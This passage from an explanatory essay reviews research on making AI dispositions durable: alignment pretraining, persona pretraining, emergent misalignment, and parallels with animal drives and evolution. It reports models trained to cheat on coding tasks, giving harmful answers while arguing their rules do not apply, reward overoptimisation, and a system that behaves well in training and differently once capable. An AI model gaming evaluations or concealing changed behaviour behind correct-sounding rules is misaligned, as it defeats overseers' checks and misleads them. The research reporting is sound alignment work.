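If dispositions learned in pretraining are harder to change than those learned later, a developer should instil the desired ones during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text, and another got text without discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then had identical post-training, with over 2 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when given two options, as a share of scenarios. The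 second column gives the results when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

The gap between the first and last models narrowed from 36 points to about 24, so roughly two-thirds of the effect survived. With other instructions, about 60% to 80% survived. Before post-training, the good documents also cut the misaligned share from 40% to 6% in scenarios that none of them covered.

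In the third row, the model that behaved worst before post-training behaved better than the ordinary model afterward, so innate performance alone can be a misleading measure of a prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

They also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming. Misalignment stayed near its post-training level, although Ji and colleagues' theory predicts a drift back toward pretrained behavior. As in the example with w, training that had little to do with alignment did not change the disposition. But training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced emergent misalignment in all four models, and no type of pretraining consistently protected against it.

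These models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training at the leading companies. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment on a model comparable to its o4-mini. Training on documents about misbehaving AI made the model less aligned in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

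### When to add the disposition

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining data. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the text. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining and others only near the end. After identical post-training, the models trained on them throughout followed the constitution more closely and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

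The researchers then trained all the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model became worse at following the constitution, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Refusals were less durable. In one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections did not clearly help. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training largely restored both refusals and adherence to the constitution.

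Other experiments give conflicting results about timing. In Tice and colleagues' tests without a special instruction, the misaligned share was 15% when good documents were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, close to the 13% when they were added throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports the best results after ordinary fine-tuning when safety data was introduced 20 to 60% of the way through pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that mixing even a little of the later training data into pretraining helps a model retain what it learns from that data. Some exposure before post-training usually helps, but nobody has established the best time for it.

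### When later rewards oppose the disposition

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition as well as erode it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in conversations. They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. However, the comparison model had gone through none of this reinforcement learning, so a long course of reinforcement learning might have made the behavior more durable whatever traits it rewarded.

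A harder case is later training that directly rewards the opposite behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking one of those two rules. The models still learned to cheat on coding tasks. They were slower than the original model to start giving harmful answers, but by the end did so nearly as often.

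Some of the earlier training survived. The models cheated less than the original on written tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks. They also seemed to retain the rule against harm while breaking it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. A developer who asked such a model to state its rules might get the right ones and miss the change in its behavior.

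### Drives that keep acting

Experience changes an animal's brain, but for as long as the animal lives, its cells keep using their DNA to maintain the circuits that produce hunger, thirst and fear. Learning changes what the animal eats and where it looks for food, but doesn't stop it from getting hungry. Some drives first appear after years of learning, as sexual interest does at puberty.

Drives like these can undo training. The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, gave examples in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a container. Once it had two coins to deposit, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the container without letting go, much as raccoons handle prey in water. It did this more and more, even though the rubbing and dipping delayed its food.

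A drive can also change the effect of something an animal has already learned. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a dose of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats turned away from it. When the researchers then made the rats short of salt, the rats approached the lever and nibbled it at once, before they had tasted the salt water in their new state. They needed no retraining because the drive acted on the existing association.

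In the example with w, a continuing drive would pull the weight back toward 1 while training pulled it toward 0. If the drive is λ times as strong as the opposing pull, w settles at

w = λ/(1 + λ).

When the drive and the opposing reward are equally strong, w ends at 0.5, and when the drive is four times as strong, w ends at 0.8. The starting value does not affect where w ends. A continuing drive therefore keeps the disposition from disappearing completely, but a strong enough opposing reward can still reduce it to very little.

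The artificial equivalent would be a separate component that computes a reward whenever the system learns, with weights that later training cannot change. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents inherited one, an evaluation network that stayed fixed for life. For language models, the closest equivalent in these studies is Minder and colleagues' use of old safety examples, which made up about 5% of the later training.

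Khursheed and colleagues tried something similar by continuing to reward the constitution during the opposing training. This slowed the rise in harmful answers without stopping it, and it did not reduce cheating on coding tasks. But they applied the constitution reward to different prompts from the ones where misconduct was rewarded, whereas a drive like hunger persists even in situations where an animal has learned to ignore it. A fairer test of a continuing drive would apply both rewards to the same prompts and vary their relative strength.

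A developer who fine-tunes a model can leave out the reward component, by choice or by oversight, whereas an animal cannot remove its own hypothalamus. Most language models also stop learning once they are released, so a component that supplied only rewards would then have no effect. To influence behavior directly, as hunger does in animals, the component would have to act while the model runs. A fixed component also cannot correct its own mistakes, which matters when the surroundings change.

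### Supernormal stimuli

Tinbergen and his colleagues found that animals sometimes respond more strongly to a crude imitation, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck offered chicks a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip. It drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. In earlier work, male grayling butterflies chased black paper models more readily than models in the female's natural brown. Oystercatchers prefer a giant artificial egg to their own.

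New products can have the same effect by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light somewhat like a female's wing covers. The males ignored other kinds of bottles.

Selection can shape a detector only through the objects that animals encounter. Suppose that every egg in a nest weighs 40 to 50 grams, that heavier eggs are more likely to hatch, and that nothing above 50 grams ever turns up. The rule "prefer the heavier egg" then works every time. Adding "but not above 60 grams" would take more information and bring no benefit, so selection would not favor it. A bird with the simple rule will choose a 500-gram dummy over any real egg. A tight limit on information makes such open-ended rules more likely, and tests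 under familiar conditions will not reveal this disadvantage of compression.

When imprinting goes wrong, an animal attaches to the wrong object because the right one was missing. Supernormal stimuli are more worrying for a designer because the animal prefers the substitute even when the real thing is available. A capable system would also tend to find such stimuli, because it searches for whatever its detector scores most highly.

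Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. They treated one reward model as the true goal, trained others to imitate it, and then selected answers that the imitations scored highly. Let d measure how far this selection moves the model's behavior from its starting point. When they simply took the best of many answers, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd),

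where α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps going up. With α = 2 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at d = 4, and by d = 8 the whole gain has gone. A developer can use the position of the peak to compare built-in rewards, provided that a better measure of the true goal exists for the test.

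### Contraception, diet and the goals of evolution

Human drives may be the most important example of built-in dispositions that fail in new conditions. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception and eat food that harms them. Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence, and they conclude that the process failed to make that intelligence pursue what the process had selected for. Others think that evolution did rather well at this, or that the comparison with AI is misleading.

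*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that built-in dispositions fail to keep serving the criterion they were selected for. Natural selection consistently favored one thing, the spread of genes, for hundreds of millions of years, yet it produced minds that do not care about it. Hardly anyone wants as many copies of their genes as possible. A man who did would sacrifice a lot to donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. People have drives for sex, food, status and affection, which led to descendants in ancestral conditions. Once people understood reproduction, they used that knowledge to have sex without having children. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. At that rate, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

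Diet gives more direct experimental evidence that modern products can exploit old drives. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat as much as they liked of ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for two weeks. The meals offered had the same calories, sugar, fat and fiber. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms. Diet is weaker evidence about reproduction, however, because much of the harm from overeating comes after people have had children.

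On this view, the gap between drives and fitness always existed, but nobody could have seen it by watching people without contraception. An AI system could likewise behave well throughout training because it has no better way to satisfy its drives, then behave differently once it is capable enough to find one.

Cannell argued the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). If the goal was to spread human genes, humans are one of the great successes in the history of life. There were perhaps a few million people before farming, and there are now more than 8 billion. Intelligence made this growth possible, and people's inherited drives were good enough that they used it to have more descendants. Many people also want children for their own sake. Reliable contraception has been common for only two or three generations, and if people who still choose large families pass on some of that inclination,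 selection may already be making it more common.

Kaj Sotala (2023) objected to the idea that evolution has a goal at all. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait in a particular environment. Selection favored a taste for sugar where sugar was scarce, and the same taste in a supermarket doesn't violate any goal of evolution. Quintin Pope (2023) argued that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution could change only the genome, and each result took a generation, whereas a developer can shape the trained network itself, inspect its behavior and correct it many times a day. Pope thinks AI training is more like learning within a single lifetime, in which people usually do come to value the kinds of things their reward circuits reinforce.

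Cannell's population figures mainly measure how well the drives worked under the old conditions, so they are less reassuring about new ones. Most of the growth came before people could easily separate sex from reproduction. Growth has since slowed from over 2% a year in the 1960s to under 1%, and fertility is generally lowest in rich countries, where people have the most control over reproduction. Sotala's point is sound as biology, but it offers a designer little reassurance, because a designer does have an aim for new conditions and selection on past performance does not supply one.

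Pope's objection is the strongest, and it weakens the inference from evolution to ordinary AI training. It weakens the inference much less for systems built from compressed priors, because a designer who relies on such a prior has chosen to work largely as evolution did. To retain the advantages Pope describes, the designer would have to keep checking and correcting the system after the prior has shaped it.

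Both sides can accept that inherited drives matched reproduction fairly well in one range of conditions and much less well in another, but they disagree about how much this reveals about AI. The case shows that a system's long record of good results can depend on its not yet having certain options, though it does not show that a capable system must end up with bad goals.

### Variation between individuals

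The same genome can also produce different animals because of random variation during development, which biologists call developmental noise. Nine-banded armadillos usually give birth to genetically identical quadruplets, and small random differences in gene activity early in development have lasting effects on each one. In fruit flies, chance differences in the wiring of certain visual neurons affect how directly a fly walks toward an object.

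The g-networks that Shuvaev and colleagues used have no such noise, since a given generator always produces the same weights. Lachi, Huang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, added it in a model called the stochastic genomic bottleneck. They sort neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and a program draws the weight of every connection between those types at random:

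weight = μ + σ × (a random number from a standard bell curve).

Two layers of 1,000 neurons, each with 20 types, have a million connections between them, but the genome stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each pair of types, or 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 numbers. Every run of the program generates a new network from the same genome. To train the genome, the researchers sample networks, measure their errors on the task and adjust the means and standard deviations. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a preset one, which also stops the randomness from shrinking to zero.

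Lachi and colleagues compared this model with the deterministic one on handwritten digits and small color photographs. Without further training, the deterministic version did better at low compression and the stochastic version did better at high compression. The two models also encode weights differently, one through cell types and the other through a small network, so randomness may not fully explain the difference in performance.

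Control tasks were harder for the stochastic model. The researchers trained it to make simulated robots run, using a four-legged "ant" and the two-legged HalfCheetah from the earlier compression experiment. With no compression, meaning as many cell types as neurons in a hidden layer, sampled networks earned about 75% of an ordinary network's reward with the ant and 45% with HalfCheetah. Performance fell gradually with fewer types and then dropped sharply at around 16.

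The researchers also sampled 100 networks from a genome trained on the ant's normal body and tested each with normal and lengthened legs. Scores varied widely in both cases. Networks that ran well on normal legs tended to do better on long ones, with a correlation of 0.64, but performance on normal legs explained only about 41% of the variation in performance on long ones. In another test, 100 sampled networks controlled a simulated robot called ANYmal on rough ground and on stairs. A network's performance on stairs did not usefully predict its performance on rough ground, as the correlation was 0.065, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

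Lachi and colleagues argue that this variation can be an advantage. On the ant task, sampled networks did better on average than a single network with every weight set to its mean. This is less surprising given that training had scored only sampled networks, never the mean one. The argument from changing environments is stronger. Suppose one kind of animal leaves three offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, while another kind does the reverse. A population of only the first kind dies out in the first dry year. If chance makes half the animals one kind and half the other, the population averages 1.5 offspring per animal every year.

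Evolution can accept the loss of half the animals each year if the population survives. A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI system cannot make the same trade when one unsafe copy could do serious harm. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one copy in 100 has it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Such a fault would barely change the average score, so a developer would have to test every copy and judge the genome by its worst results.

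Current AI systems have the opposite problem. All copies of a trained model share the same weights, so their errors are correlated. If the model has a 1% chance of a fault, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that every copy does. We can therefore learn about every copy by testing one, although their outputs still vary with the prompt and random word choice. But a fault that testing misses can appear in every copy at once, and a second copy is a poor check on the first because it is likely to make the same mistake.

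A developer could generate 100 networks, test them and copy only the best one. Lachi and colleagues similarly suggest choosing sampled networks with good innate performance and training them further. Copying a single network would remove the variation between copies, but the quality of the choice would depend on the tests. With ANYmal, choosing the network that performed best on stairs would have done almost nothing to improve performance on rough ground.
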